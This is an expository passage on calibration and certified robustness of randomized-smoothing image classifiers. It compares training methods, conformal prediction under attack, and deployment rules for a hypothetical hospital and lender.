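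At R = 3σ, lost confidence is certainly a large part of the problem, because with 100,000 copies the guaranteed confidence of a right answer cannot exceed 0.31. At smaller ratios of R to σ, separate totals for right and wrong answers would show how large a part it plays. The CBS formula adds these two totals, so publishing them separately would require no new experiments.

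## Can a model be trained for both?

Training can lower the worst-case calibration error at large radii without lowering certified accuracy, but the improvement is modest. The best network on CIFAR-10 still has an estimated worst-case ECE of 47% at R = 1.0. Other training methods proposed for better calibration or uncertainty have different aims, such as a lower ECE on unattacked images, a larger certified radius or a better ranking of errors. Few of the studies compare their method with correcting the confidence after training, the alternative that takes the least computation.

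### Training on the perturbations that harm calibration most

Ordinary adversarial training uses perturbations that raise the cross-entropy loss. Emde and colleagues propose adversarial calibration training for smoothed classifiers, which uses perturbations that raise a calibration error instead:

min over θ of E[ L_CE(f(x + γ*), y) ], where γ* maximises L_cal subject to ‖γ‖ ≤ ε

Here f gives the averaged scores of the smoothed classifier, and L_cal is either the Brier score or the ECE. Training still adjusts the parameters θ to minimise ordinary cross-entropy, so L_cal affects only the choice of perturbation.

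The Brier version is close to ordinary adversarial training. When the model is right, its confidence is the score of the true class, and lowering that score raises both the cross-entropy and the top-label Brier score, so both attacks push the image in the same direction. They differ only when the model is wrong, where the ordinary attack lowers the score of the true class and the Brier attack raises the score of the wrong class the model chose.

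The ACCE version differs more, because the ECE depends on the total error in each bin. If a bin is overconfident on balance, raising any confidence in it increases the ECE, even when the answer is right. An ordinary attack would lower the confidence of that right answer. To find such perturbations, the ACCE version runs the search over bins during training:

1. Take a batch of 2,048 images, because calibration is a property of a set of predictions. (The Brier version uses 256.)
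2. Change the images by a gradient step that raises the ECE, update the assignment to bins with ADMM, and repeat up to 20 times.
3. Adjust the network's parameters to lower the cross-entropy on the perturbed images.

This attack takes only about 3% longer than the ordinary one. Fine-tuning took 350 GPU-hours in all, while checking the result by smoothing the fine-tuned networks took 2,200.

Emde and colleagues took smoothed networks that had already had ordinary adversarial training and fine-tuned each one for 10 passes through the data, with 16 combinations of settings per method. The table gives the lowest errors on CIFAR-10 among networks with similar certified accuracy (83–86% at R = 0.05, 56–59% at R = 0.5 and 35–38% at R = 1.0).

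| Fine-tuning | ACCE, R = 0.05 | ACCE, R = 0.5 | ACCE, R = 1.0 | CBS, R = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% | 49.3% | 56.4% | 0.363 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 10.0% | 42.7% | 51.7% | 0.319 |
| Brier version | 10.0% | 41.3% | 52.1% | 0.325 |
| ACCE version | 10.1% | 42.2% | 47.1% | 0.249 |

At R = 0.05, almost nothing changes. At R = 0.5, the ACCE falls by 7 to 8 points, but ordinary fine-tuning achieves nearly all of that reduction. The ACCE version is clearly better only at R = 1.0, and even there ordinary fine-tuning accounts for half of its 9-point improvement. The Brier version does no better than ordinary fine-tuning at R = 1.0, as expected, because the two attacks are so similar.

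The gain at R = 0.5 also depends on where the window of certified accuracy begins. Just below the window, at 55.2% certified accuracy, one of the original networks has an ACCE of 41.3% and a CBS of 0.195, nearly the same as the best fine-tuned results inside it. So fine-tuning at this radius adds only about one point of certified accuracy at equal calibration. The result at R = 1.0 depends less on the window. The nearest original network below that window has a certified accuracy of 34.3% and an ACCE of 52.8%, so the ACCE version keeps a lead of almost 6 points.

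An ACCE of 47% is still poor, and only about a third of the test images are classified correctly with a certificate at this radius. One of the original networks already had an ACCE of 46.7% at this radius, with a certified accuracy of 30.4%. Training may also be unable to remove all of the error. Two of the three networks chosen for fine-tuning at this radius use σ = 0.5, and at that noise level even a perfect classifier would have a worst-case ECE of 31%, only because the number of noisy copies is limited.

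Results on other small-image datasets are similar. At R = 1.0, the ACCE version lowered the ACCE from 48.0% to 43.8% on FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing), from 60.2% to 49.7% on SVHN (house numbers) and from 60.5% to 53.1% on CIFAR-100. The Brier version made no difference on FashionMNIST and was slightly harmful on SVHN. These figures are less certain than those for CIFAR-10 because they come from 500 images per dataset, and those same images were used to pick the best of many networks.

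On ImageNet, the gain was only 1 to 2 points. The best variant there, which adds the calibration error itself to the training loss, lowered the ACCE at R = 1.0 from 66.1% to 64.2%.

### Softer labels for images that are easy to attack

Attacks can also guide training without making the network robust. In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured the smallest change to each test image that altered a standard network's prediction, then sorted the images into ten equal groups by the size of that change. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the network was most overconfident on the images that were easiest to attack and almost perfectly calibrated on the hardest. The trend was the same on ImageNet, except that the group easiest to attack was relatively well calibrated.

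Their method builds on label smoothing, which replaces the target of 1 for the true class with a slightly lower number and divides the rest equally among all classes. Adaptive label smoothing chooses a separate target for each of the ten groups and updates it after every pass through the data:

new target = old target − α · (confidence − accuracy)

Confidence and accuracy come from the matching group of held-out images, and α sets the size of the update. If the target is 0.95, α is 0.1, and a group has a mean confidence of 0.85 but an accuracy of 0.70, the new target is 0.935. Sorting the training images by confidence instead would not work, because a network is nearly 100% confident on almost all of them.

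The table gives the ECE. The attacks that sort the images run once, on a separately trained network, in one of the last two rows and throughout training in the other.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Corrupted CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 2.5% | 6.1% | 18.2% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.8% | 4.3% | 14.0% |
| Same label smoothing for all | 1.1% | 2.8% | 16.3% |
| Adaptive, sorted once | – | 2.6% | 14.2% |
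| Adaptive, sorted throughout | 0.6% | 2.3% | 13.2% |

Adaptive smoothing has the lowest ECE in every column, with almost no change in accuracy. On corrupted images, however, its lower-compute version does no better than temperature scaling. Results were stronger on CIFAR-10-C, where the lower-compute version cut a smaller network's ECE from 16.7% to 6.4%, compared with 10.1% for uniform label smoothing. Qin and colleagues then extended the method to ensembles of five networks by setting the targets from the averaged prediction, which lowered ECE to 4.4%.

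This method trains the network only on clean images and uses attacks only to sort them, although Emde and colleagues describe it as improving calibration through adversarial training. It improves ECE on ordinary and corrupted inputs, but it was not designed to resist attacks and offers no guarantee.

Qin and colleagues also tested confidence-calibrated adversarial training, which teaches a network to give attacked images low confidence. On clean images, it barely improved calibration on CIFAR-10 (ECE of 2.4%) and worsened it on CIFAR-100 (8.0%).

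### "Calibrated" confidence that only enlarges the radius

Research on randomized smoothing sometimes uses "calibration" for any control over confidence that enlarges the certified radius. A higher vote share always gives a larger radius, whether or not the answer is more likely to be right. Suppose a group of predictions all have a vote share of 0.90 and 90% are right. Each has a radius of 1.28σ, and the group's ECE is 0. If training raises every vote share to 0.99 while accuracy stays at 90%, the radius grows to 2.33σ and the ECE rises to 0.09.

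*SmoothMix* starts from the observation that smoothed classifiers are often very confident on images that an attack has moved a long way. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the true class received 66% of the votes on clean images on average. After an attack of length 5, the leading wrong class received 82%. Such confident regions near an image push the class boundary towards it and shrink its radius. The method flattens them in three steps:

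1. Move the image x in the direction that raises the loss, with no fixed limit on the distance, to reach a point x̃.
2. Mix the two images as (1 − λ)x + λx̃, with λ drawn at random between 0 and ½.
3. Train on the mixture with the label (1 − λ)F̂(x) + λ/C, where F̂(x) is the network's own smoothed prediction for x and C is the number of classes.

The label moves towards equal scores for all classes as the image moves towards x̃. The limit of ½ exists because an attack on a smoothed classifier can turn an image into a convincing example of another class, for which high confidence would be appropriate.

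This label does not depend on whether the network's confidence matches its accuracy. If the network is 95% confident in a wrong answer for x, the new label largely preserves that mistake, and only the ordinary part of the loss penalizes it. The main results are therefore radii and certified accuracies. At σ = 0.5, *SmoothMix* raised the average certified radius on CIFAR-10 from 0.720 for the best earlier method to 0.737, while accuracy fell from 64.3% to 61.8%.

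CAT-RS, which favors easy images as noted earlier, also treats training images differently according to how robust they are. Jeong, Kim and Shin (2023) introduced it in *Confidence-Aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness*. "Confidence" here means the share of noisy copies that the base classifier gets right, and computing it requires the true label. For each training image, the method makes four noisy copies and draws a number K from the binomial distribution with that share as its success probability. It then trains on the K copies with the lowest loss, or on one copy if K is 0. It also searches near each copy for the noise that most disturbs the prediction and trains against the worst case it finds, but only when K is 4.

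An image with two of its four copies classified correctly has a 1 in 16 chance of receiving this extra training, while an image with all four correct always receives it. Easy images therefore gain certified radius, and the model does not have to make hard images robust at the expense of others. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the average certified radius rose from 0.737 with *SmoothMix* to 0.757. On ImageNet at σ = 1, it rose from 1.047 to 1.071.

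Leaving hard images at a low vote share might also help calibration, since the network often gets them wrong. But Jeong and colleagues leave the connection between robustness and calibration to future research. Both methods keep the usual guarantee on the predicted class without adding one on the calibration error.

### Training the uncertainty itself

Two methods from 2026 train a network's uncertainty along with its answers. Both use a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities, with one positive parameter α_c per class. The predicted probability of class c is α_c/S, where S is the sum of the parameters. A larger S concentrates the distribution more around that prediction. For example, the parameters (8, 1, 1) and (80, 10, 10) both give the first class a probability of 0.8, but the second set represents ten times as much evidence.

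Sournac and colleagues use this in EV-AT, the evidential method compared earlier with other training methods on its ranking of errors for clean, corrupted and attacked images. During training, an attack searches for the perturbation that most changes the logarithms of the parameters, and the loss penalises that change. At test time, the system rejects inputs whose predicted probabilities are too evenly spread. This rule does not use the total S directly, so it would treat the two sets of parameters above the same way.

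The goal is selective classification, in which the system answers only when it is certain enough. Sournac and colleagues tested it with AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 and averaged the clean and attacked results over four kinds of data augmentation. EV-AT reached an accuracy of 71.8% and an AUGRC of 6.5%, compared with 70.3% and 7.7% for TRADES-AWP, the best earlier compromise. Against ℓ2 attacks of size 128/255, EV-AT had an AUGRC of 2.5%, compared with 3.6% for IKL-AT.

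Part of this comes from better ranking, not just fewer errors. With one kind of augmentation, EV-AT and TRADES-AWP are almost equally accurate under attack (56.5% and 56.4%), but their AUCs by the earlier formula are about 0.96 and 0.93. However, plain adversarial training reaches an AUC of 0.97 in the same test with an accuracy of only 52.1%.

The ablations cast some doubt on how much the special attack contributes. Replacing it with an ordinary cross-entropy attack slightly improved AUGRC, from 6.7% to 6.4%, and lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points. Weight perturbation, an existing technique that also disturbs the network's parameters during training, matters more. Without it, AUGRC rose to 8.2%, slightly worse than the 7.9% of plain adversarial training. But adding weight perturbation to plain adversarial training worsened AUGRC to 8.4%, so the gain seems to come from combining it with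 the rest of the method.

EV-AT has no certificate. Sournac and colleagues prove that if an attack changes each log α_c by at most ρ, no predicted probability changes by more than a factor of e^(2ρ), which is 1.22 for ρ = 0.1. But they do not prove a limit on ρ for all allowed perturbations, and training only reduces the changes that PGD finds.

Lu and colleagues address the overconfidence of CLIP under attack. Their method, UCAT, turns the cosine similarity between the image and each class description into a Dirichlet parameter:

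α_c = exp((similarity + 1) / 0.07)

The softmax scores depend only on differences between similarities, but the Dirichlet parameters also depend on how large the similarities are. Similarities of 0.30 and 0.20 give the same softmax scores as 0.10 and 0.00, but about 17 times as much total evidence. UCAT fine-tunes the image network on attacked images with a cross-entropy loss and a second loss that penalises the difference between the Dirichlet distributions for the attacked image and the clean one.

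Lu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on one dataset and tested it on 16. At an ℓ∞ limit of 1/255, average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 0.5% to 30.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 64.5% to 54.2%. In another table, they report 5.6% for the original model under the same attack. Cross-entropy alone gave 28.7% under attack and 43.8% on clean images, so the Dirichlet loss mainly preserves clean accuracy.

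UCAT has a lower reported ECE under AutoAttack at 2/255 than the other fine-tuning methods. ECE measures calibration in the usual sense, and AutoAttack is designed to cause wrong answers. A different attack could increase the error further, because UCAT has no guarantee. Good calibration is also hard to achieve here because UCAT correctly classifies about 45% of clean images but only 21% of those attacked at 2/255, so its mean confidence would have to fall by about 24 points under attack to match accuracy in both cases.

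### Would correcting the confidence afterwards do as well?

Qin and colleagues make the most direct comparison. On CIFAR-10, adaptive label smoothing improves on temperature scaling by less than 0.2 points of ECE, which hardly justifies retraining. On CIFAR-100 the advantage is 2 points, but temperature scaling did unusually badly there. It left an ECE of 4.3%, while Guo and colleagues had used it to reach 1.3% on the same dataset with a different network.

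Applying an increasing correction g after smoothing can also reduce the worst-case ECE in certified calibration, because it changes the certified range from l to u into g(l) to g(u). The earlier classifier, with a constant confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 90%, had a range of 0.61–0.99 at R = σ and a worst-case ECE of 0.45. If g moves every score halfway towards 0.90, the range shrinks to 0.76–0.94 and the worst-case ECE falls to 0.31. On a real classifier, whose confidence varies, g worsens clean calibration because it also lowers high scores that were correct.

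Reporting a score of 0.5 for every prediction is a useful benchmark because no attacker can alter the score, which guarantees a Brier score of exactly 0.25. At R = 1.0, the ACCE version of adversarial calibration training has a CBS of 0.249, which is practically the same, while the CBS without fine-tuning is far worse at 0.363. Since a constant score is useless for deciding which cases need a doctor, a low ACCE or CBS alone is weak evidence of informative confidence. Emde and colleagues' comparison includes no correction after smoothing, so it does not show how much of the 9-point gain such a correction could match.

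An operator can train a model with *SmoothMix* or CAT-RS to enlarge its certified radii, which recalibration cannot do, and then recalibrate the model to correct its confidence.

UCAT is meant to lower confidence only under attack, which a single temperature cannot do. Showing that it succeeds would require fitting a temperature to each competing model and comparing the ECE on clean and attacked images.

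Recalibration cannot improve the ranking of errors either, so a fair evaluation compares EV-AT with other training methods. Plain adversarial training ranks errors about as well as EV-AT does.

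## What should someone deploying a certified classifier do?

Anyone who acts on a certified classifier's confidence should use the certified lower bound of that confidence, not the score alone. Even when the class is guaranteed, an attacker can change the score enough to move a case across a decision threshold, and using the lower bound prevents this. It also creates more work for human reviewers, who may have to check every case if the assumed attack is large compared with the noise level σ. The protection holds only if the attacker alters the input no more than assumed, which the operator often cannot verify.

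### A hospital with a 90% threshold

Suppose a hospital reads scans with a smoothed classifier at σ = 0.5. It accepts answers with a confidence of at least 0.90 and refers all other cases to a doctor. Confidence is the vote share across noisy copies of the scan, assuming for now an unlimited number of copies.

One scan has a confidence of 0.85, so a doctor should see it. Its certified radius is 0.52, so an attack of length 0.25 cannot change the answer. But under the range formula for confidence under attack, the same attack could raise the confidence as high as 0.94. The hospital would then accept the answer without a doctor checking it, even if it was wrong.

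The hospital sees only the image it receives, whose score s may already reflect an attack. If no attack is longer than R, the original image lies within R of the received one, so its confidence was at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) − R/σ)

The hospital can refer every case for which this bound is below 0.90 to a doctor. The bound for the attacked scan is 0.85, so a doctor would see it under this rule.

The table applies this rule to six invented cases.

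| Confidence | Lower bound, R = 0.1 | R = 0.25 | R = 0.5 | R = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.982 | 0.862 |
| 0.99 | 0.983 | 0.966 | 0.908 | 0.628 |
| 0.97 | 0.954 | 0.916 | 0.811 | 0.453 |
| 0.95 | 0.926 | 0.874 | 0.740 | 0.361 |
| 0.92 | 0.886 | 0.817 | 0.657 | 0.276 |
| 0.80 | 0.739 | 0.634 | 0.437 | 0.123 |
| Cases referred | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

If the hospital made no allowance for attacks, it would refer only the last case. At R = 0.25 it would refer half of the cases, and at R = 1 the doctors would read every scan.

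A limited number of noisy copies lowers the bounds further. With 100,000 copies, even a unanimous vote falls below the threshold once R exceeds about 2.5σ. If the hospital uses the averaged confidence instead, it has to refer every case once R exceeds about 1.2σ, even with a perfect classifier. With 1,000 copies, these limits on R drop to about 1.2σ and 0.3σ.

### What the rule guarantees

The rule limits how many mistakes the hospital accepts without review. Suppose that without an attack, the classifier has a confidence of at least 0.90 on 6,000 of 10,000 scans, and 120 of those 6,000 answers are wrong. For any scan that the hospital accepts under the rule, the classifier gave the same answer to the original scan with a confidence of at least 0.90. An attacker therefore cannot make the hospital accept more than those 120 mistakes without review.

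Even with this rule, an attacker can reduce the accuracy of the accepted answers by lowering the scores of right answers until the hospital refers them to doctors. If the hospital refers 4,000 right answers this way, the 120 mistakes could be among only 2,000 accepted answers, and accuracy would fall from 98% to 94%.

Such an attack also adds to the doctors' workload. At R = 0.25, the scan with a confidence of 0.97 passes without an attack. An attack can lower its confidence to 0.92, which reduces the lower bound to 0.81, so the scan no longer passes. To pass despite any attack of this size, a scan needs an original confidence of at least Φ(1.28 + 2R/σ), or 0.989.

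The threshold of 0.90 makes sense only for a recalibrated score. If answers with a vote share of 0.80 are right 90% of the time, the hospital can compare the lower bound with 0.80. At R = 0.25, it would then refer one of the six cases instead of three. If the vote share is overconfident, the threshold has to be higher than 0.90, and the hospital refers more cases to doctors.

### A lender's total risk, and a forced shutdown

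Emde and colleagues extend the lending example to a lender with a certified model. The certificates keep each customer's default prediction from changing and keep the model's confidence in it within a range, but the lender's profit depends on all customers together.

Suppose 1,000 customers each have a repayment confidence of 0.95, and 950 of them will repay. An attack of length σ/4 can move each score anywhere between 0.92 and 0.97. If the attacker raises them all to 0.97, the lender expects about 30 defaults and gets 50. If the attacker lowers them all to 0.92, the lender expects about 80, charges too much interest and loses customers to competitors. Each range is narrow, but the errors add up because the attacker can push every score in the same direction. The lender therefore needs a bound on the calibration of the whole set of predictions, such as the certified Brier score (CBS).

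An attacker can also exploit the lender's safety checks. Emde and colleagues point out that operators of critical systems regularly monitor accuracy and calibration, and may withdraw a model if either looks abnormal. Suppose the lender's alarm goes off at an ECE of 5%. Lowering all the scores with attacks of length σ/4 produces an ECE of about 3%, but attacks of length σ/2 produce nearly 8% and could force a shutdown without changing any answers.

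The lender can estimate the worst-case calibration error at R in advance. If that error is above the alarm level, an attack within the assumed limit may be able to shut down the system, so the lender needs a fallback such as manual credit checks. Raising the alarm level would avoid some shutdowns but also let real changes in the data go unnoticed.

Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, likewise shows that manipulating a model's uncertainty estimates can hide errors or deny people a service while accuracy stays high. As a defence, Rabanser proposes combining calibration audits with cryptographic proofs about the model's computations.

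### Choosing the radius, then the noise

The operator should decide which attacks matter and use that to fix R before choosing σ, then train classifiers at several noise levels and compare how many scans each can still classify correctly at that R without referring them to a doctor. Picking the σ with the highest certified accuracy tends to leave R at two or three times σ, where, as shown earlier, the hospital's rule would refer all or nearly all scans.

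Choosing R also means converting between measures of attack size. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) gives the conversion. For an image with d values, an ℓ2 radius r covers every ℓ∞ attack only up to size r/√d. A greyscale scan of 224 × 224 pixels has √d = 224, so a radius of 0.5 covers an attacker who changes every pixel by about half of one brightness step out of 255, but not one who changes every pixel by a full step.

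After choosing σ, the operator should recalibrate the smoothed score and then compute the worst-case figures from the recalibrated score, because recalibration also changes the confidence bounds. A report on the system should give certified accuracy, clean calibration and worst-case calibration (CBS or ACCE) together, for the same R and number of noisy copies. It should also state what share of inputs the calibration figures cover, since failing to certify most difficult inputs can make a network appear well calibrated.

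All these measurements describe the data the operator used, so after a change such as a new scanner, the hospital should label a new sample and recheck the calibration and the expected number of referrals.

Someone deploying a certified classifier should never treat a radius as the probability that a prediction is right, since even a classifier that always gives the same answer can have large radii. A large radius also doesn't show that an image is free of tampering because, as Cullen and colleagues stress, an attacked image can have a certificate too. For example, if a wrong class gets 82% of the votes at σ = 0.5, as it did on average in the earlier SmoothMix experiment, the attacked image has a certified radius of about 0.46 for the wrong answer.

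### Sets of labels instead of one confidence

Conformal prediction is an alternative that does not need a calibrated score. It returns a set of possible diagnoses instead of one diagnosis with a confidence, and guarantees that the sets contain the correct diagnosis at least, say, 90% of the time.

1. Take 99 labelled cases that the model did not train on, and record the score it gives the true label of each.
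2. Use the tenth-lowest of these scores as a threshold.
3. For a new case, return every label that scores at least the threshold.

If the new case comes from the same population, the score of its true label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It falls below the threshold in ten of them, so the set contains the true label with 90% probability.

This guarantee, called coverage, holds for any model. But *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) points out that a poorly calibrated model can produce sets that are valid but too uninformative to be useful. Coverage is also an average over the population, so it could be 94% for nine tenths of the patients and 50% for the rest, and still be about 90% overall.

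Attacks break the guarantee because an altered case no longer resembles the calibration cases. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) reports tests in which very small attacks cut the coverage of an unsmoothed CIFAR-10 network to nearly zero. Its method restores the guarantee for all ℓ2 attacks up to R by letting labels enter the set more easily. In the paper's experiments, a label normally enters if at least 60% of the noisy copies give it a score above a threshold. To allow for an attack, the method lowers this share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.6) − R/σ), which is 40% at R = σ/2. About 150 noisy copies per image are enough on CIFAR-10, while the best earlier method needed about 2,000 to keep its sets small.

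Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, use a single noisy copy per image. They aim for higher coverage on clean images so that enough remains after an attack. To guarantee 90%, they need

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) + R/σ)

which is 96% at R = σ/2 and 99% at R = σ. The table gives the average number of labels per set on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

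| R | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| 0.12 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| 0.25 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| 0.37 | 10 | 4.5 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 5.3 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 10 |

As with certified calibration, less noise is better at small radii and more noise at larger ones. The jump to ten labels comes from the small calibration set. With about 205 labelled images, the method returns every label if the target coverage is above 99.5%, and R = 0.75 at σ = 0.5 requires 99.7%. About 370 labelled images would be enough to avoid this, although the prediction sets might still be large.

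Large prediction sets create work for people, just as low confidence bounds do. On ImageNet at R = 0.06, the average set has 14 labels, and an operator who referred every case with more than one label would refer 86% of cases. A doctor may still find a short list useful, and Zargarbashi and Bojchevski cite evidence that prediction sets make human decisions faster and more accurate.

With a single copy, the guarantee also holds only on average over the random noise. The same image can get different sets on different runs, and an attacker who knows the noise in advance can break the coverage guarantee.

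Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, instead attack the calibration images. This lowers the true labels' scores and therefore the threshold, which makes the prediction sets larger at test time. They aimed for 90% coverage and accepted anything from 88% to 92%. For a given calibration attack, coverage stayed in this band over a range of test-time attack strengths.

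Their theory predicts that a stronger calibration attack moves this range towards stronger test attacks without widening it, but in the experiments the range also widened. Adversarially trained networks gave much smaller prediction sets than ordinary ones. The experiments used only a single-step gradient attack for both calibration and testing. A stronger attack could push coverage below the band, so the method offers no worst-case guarantee.

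### What a certificate costs

The noise that smoothing adds for protection lowers accuracy, so the operator will see more errors or referrals on ordinary inputs even if nobody ever attacks.

The computing time varies greatly with the size of the network. The running times in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* imply that classifying 100,000 noisy copies of one ImageNet photograph on a modern graphics card takes about 20 seconds with a 50-layer network and about 55 minutes with a diffusion denoiser and a large transformer. For a few hundred scans a day, 20 seconds each may be acceptable, but 55 minutes is not.

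*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reduces this computation by giving up the guarantee for individual inputs. Its method, ProxC, runs the full certificate only on a few hundred unlabelled calibration images. It then finds a score threshold that few of the images that fail certification exceed after random noise is added once. For a new image, it checks whether the score of one noisy copy exceeds the threshold.

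ProxC guarantees that, on average, at most 5% of all cases are ones where it approves an image whose answer an attack has changed. The table shows results on ImageNet at R = 0.14 and σ = 0.5.

| Method | Network runs per image | Images certified |
|---|---|---|
| Full certificate | 2,000 | 70.1% |
| ProxC alone | 51 | 56.1% |
| ProxC, then the full certificate if it rejects | 829 | 72.4% |

In the second row, 50 of the 51 runs determine the answer and only one certifies it. The last row can exceed the first because ProxC approves some images that the full certificate would reject. On its own, ProxC wrongly approved at most 2.3% of the images.

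The savings come mainly at small radii. ProxC alone certified 29% of the images at R = 0.5, compared with 55% for the full certificate, and has no reported result at R = 0.75. To keep false approvals under attack below 5% at that larger radius, the single-copy version has to keep them below 0.08% on the calibration images, a rate too low to establish with a few hundred images.

A 5% limit is weak for the hospital. It would allow up to 500 changed answers among 10,000 scans, while the lower-bound rule lets through at most the 120 mistakes that would have escaped review anyway. ProxC also certifies only the class, so it cannot replace the confidence bounds in that rule. Its developers suggest it for tasks that tolerate some errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding when to run the full certificate.

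### Does a guarantee make the system secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet amount to security and may even harm it. They warn of "security theater", in which operators who hear of a guarantee drop other precautions. Certified radii can also help an attacker, because they give a minimum distance to the nearest input that the classifier would label differently. Operators should therefore show radii only to people they trust.

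Cullen and colleagues accept the objection that even an incomplete improvement helps, but they expect overconfidence in the guarantee to outweigh the benefit. This is a prediction about how people will behave, and they offer no measurements of it.

The case for certificates is that attackers have repeatedly broken defences that lack proofs. A certificate is also useful when the received image may already have been attacked. If the certified radius around that image is at least R and the attacker changed the original by no more than R, the classifier gives both images the same answer. Cullen and colleagues agree, but point out that this answer may be wrong. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether an operator can know R.

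That assumption is hard to defend in the hospital. Researchers usually limit attacks to small changes because a person might notice larger ones. But no doctor looks at the scans that the hospital accepts automatically, so an attacker who can alter the files has little reason to keep the changes within R. The assumption is more plausible if another check, by a person or a program, would stop visibly altered images.

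Certification is still a research technology. Cullen and colleagues say certification projects are at "low levels of technology readiness" and call for secure, openly auditable code and for tests on data closer to real uses than the standard image collections. In medicine, *CalCErt* describes its calibration bounds as an exploratory first step.

Cullen and colleagues discuss two general frameworks that already apply to organisations using AI, the security standard ISO/IEC 27001:2022 and the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST. Both treat risk as something to monitor continuously. Cullen and colleagues suggest that recording certificates may be enough for a small organisation to satisfy an auditor, while larger organisations need to fit certificates into a wider system of checks.

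One such check, which requires no assumption about R, is for the hospital to have doctors read a random 5% of the scans it accepts automatically. If an attacker gets 100 wrong answers accepted, the chance that none of them is in the sample is about 0.6%. The doctors' readings also provide the labels needed to test whether the confidence is still calibrated.
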